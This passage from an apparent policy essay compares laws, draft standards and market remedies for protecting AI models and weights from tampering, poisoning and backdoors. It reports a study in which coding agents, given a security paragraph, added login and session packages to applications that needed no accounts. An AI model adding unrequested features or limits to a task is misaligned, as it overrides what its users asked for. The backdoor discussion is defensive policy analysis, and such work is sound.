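Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. An attack that corrupts the product's important data or functions can count as severe. From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to protect programs, data and settings from unauthorised changes. The Act may not cover an AI service that customers reach only over the internet if the service isn't part of a covered product.

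Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, it also explicitly requires measures against attacks that poison training data or models. This second duty, which deals more directly with tampering, was originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, largely because the technical standards weren't ready.

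SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusually explicit about integrity. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. But the law sets no minimum standard, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. It covers altered weights only when the alteration causes death or injury, so a developer wouldn't have to report a model that secretly favoured one political party.

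SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a single fine would be cheaper than the four-week delay in the worked example from the economic models, which cost the company $6 million. The law probably influences companies more through publicity and its protections for employees who report problems.

NIST's draft guidance for AI data centres is voluntary. It discusses poisoned datasets, corrupted firmware and insiders, and recommends that a person approve critical steps such as putting a model into production. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, the draft divides responsibility between the data centre's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, but puts more emphasis on the operator. The draft leaves buildings, power systems and personnel to a separate project. Wiley Rein also points out that earlier NIST publications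 became conditions of federal contracts, so this guidance may become mandatory for companies that sell to the government.

### Mandates, buying power or the market

People who agree that companies spend too little on security disagree about the remedy. Making companies liable for the losses they cause others follows most directly from the economics. If the company in the worked example had to pay for the $30 million that outsiders stood to lose, its best security budget would rise from $1.24 million to $3.47 million, without anyone having to tell it which controls to buy.

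Liability only works if victims can trace their losses. If they succeed in one case out of five, which is probably optimistic for a well-hidden backdoor, the company has $16 million at stake instead of $40 million. Its best budget is then about $1.83 million, which closes only about a quarter of the gap.

A mandate can be enforced without tracing harm, because an inspector can check, before anything goes wrong, whether a company requires two people to approve a release. It would also suit developers who are racing each other. Choosing what to require is difficult. Rescorla (2026) warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that policy makers struggle to tell effective measures from useless or harmful ones in such a fast-moving field. A requirement to hash deployed weights would stay useful, but a requirement to use a particular filter for poisoned data might lock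 in a tool that attackers already know how to evade.

Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary standards and government help. They want NIST to write detailed frameworks, intelligence agencies to test developers' defences, and private security firms to test frontier models by trying to poison them. They would limit this to frontier developers, to spare smaller companies the cost. The Foundation for American Innovation would add requirements for AI training to NIST's existing high-security controls, which would be quicker than writing a new standard.

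Large buyers could give voluntary standards some force by requiring them in contracts. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. If the department made checkpoint protection a condition of those contracts, it would be doing on a large scale what Naiakshina and colleagues did with a sentence in a job offer. But a developer with enough commercial customers could turn the contract down, and a company that never sells to the government would have no reason to comply.

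Others would leave the matter to customers and insurers but give them better information. Andrew Whinston, who worked on the spam experiments, wants a government-backed body to rate companies' security much as Moody's rates bonds. He and colleagues suggest that insurers could use the ratings to set premiums. This approach requires the least from regulators and is supported by an experiment, but it has the narrowest reach because it can only reward controls that outsiders can check.

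Public ratings could cover signed models and open servers, while contracts or mandates could cover approval rules and logs inside a company. Reliable tests for backdoors need research funding, and neither fines nor ratings will produce them quickly.

### When compliance replaces security

Every remedy except a public rating creates paperwork, and critics object that companies will spend on the paperwork instead of on security. The shift in American job adverts from defence to compliance is consistent with this objection, as are the certificate bonuses that McCormack and colleagues heard about.

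In the worked example, suppose a new rule makes the company spend $500,000 a year on reports and audits that protect nothing. If the security budget stays at $1.24 million, only $740,000 is left for real controls, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 22% to about 29%. A company that weighed costs carefully would raise the budget to $1.74 million, because it must pay for the reports either way and its best spending on real controls would still be $1.24 million. The objection therefore depends on managers setting the security budget in advance, as many seem to do, judging by Proofpoint's survey of security chiefs.

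The wording of a rule matters too. Andročec's security paragraph listed specific mechanisms, such as password hashing and secure login cookies, and the agents often added them where they made no sense. Of 38 comparable applications whose specifications involved no user accounts, 36 gained login or session packages with the paragraph, compared with 17 without it. Similarly, a rule that required model signing from everyone might lead a hospital that only uses AI products to add signing it has no use for.

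A rule could instead require a result and let the company choose the method. For example, an inspector might replace a model on one server with a slightly altered copy and require the company to notice within a day. Paperwork wouldn't help a company pass, but the inspector would need the legal power to run the test, and a company that knew the date could prepare for it.
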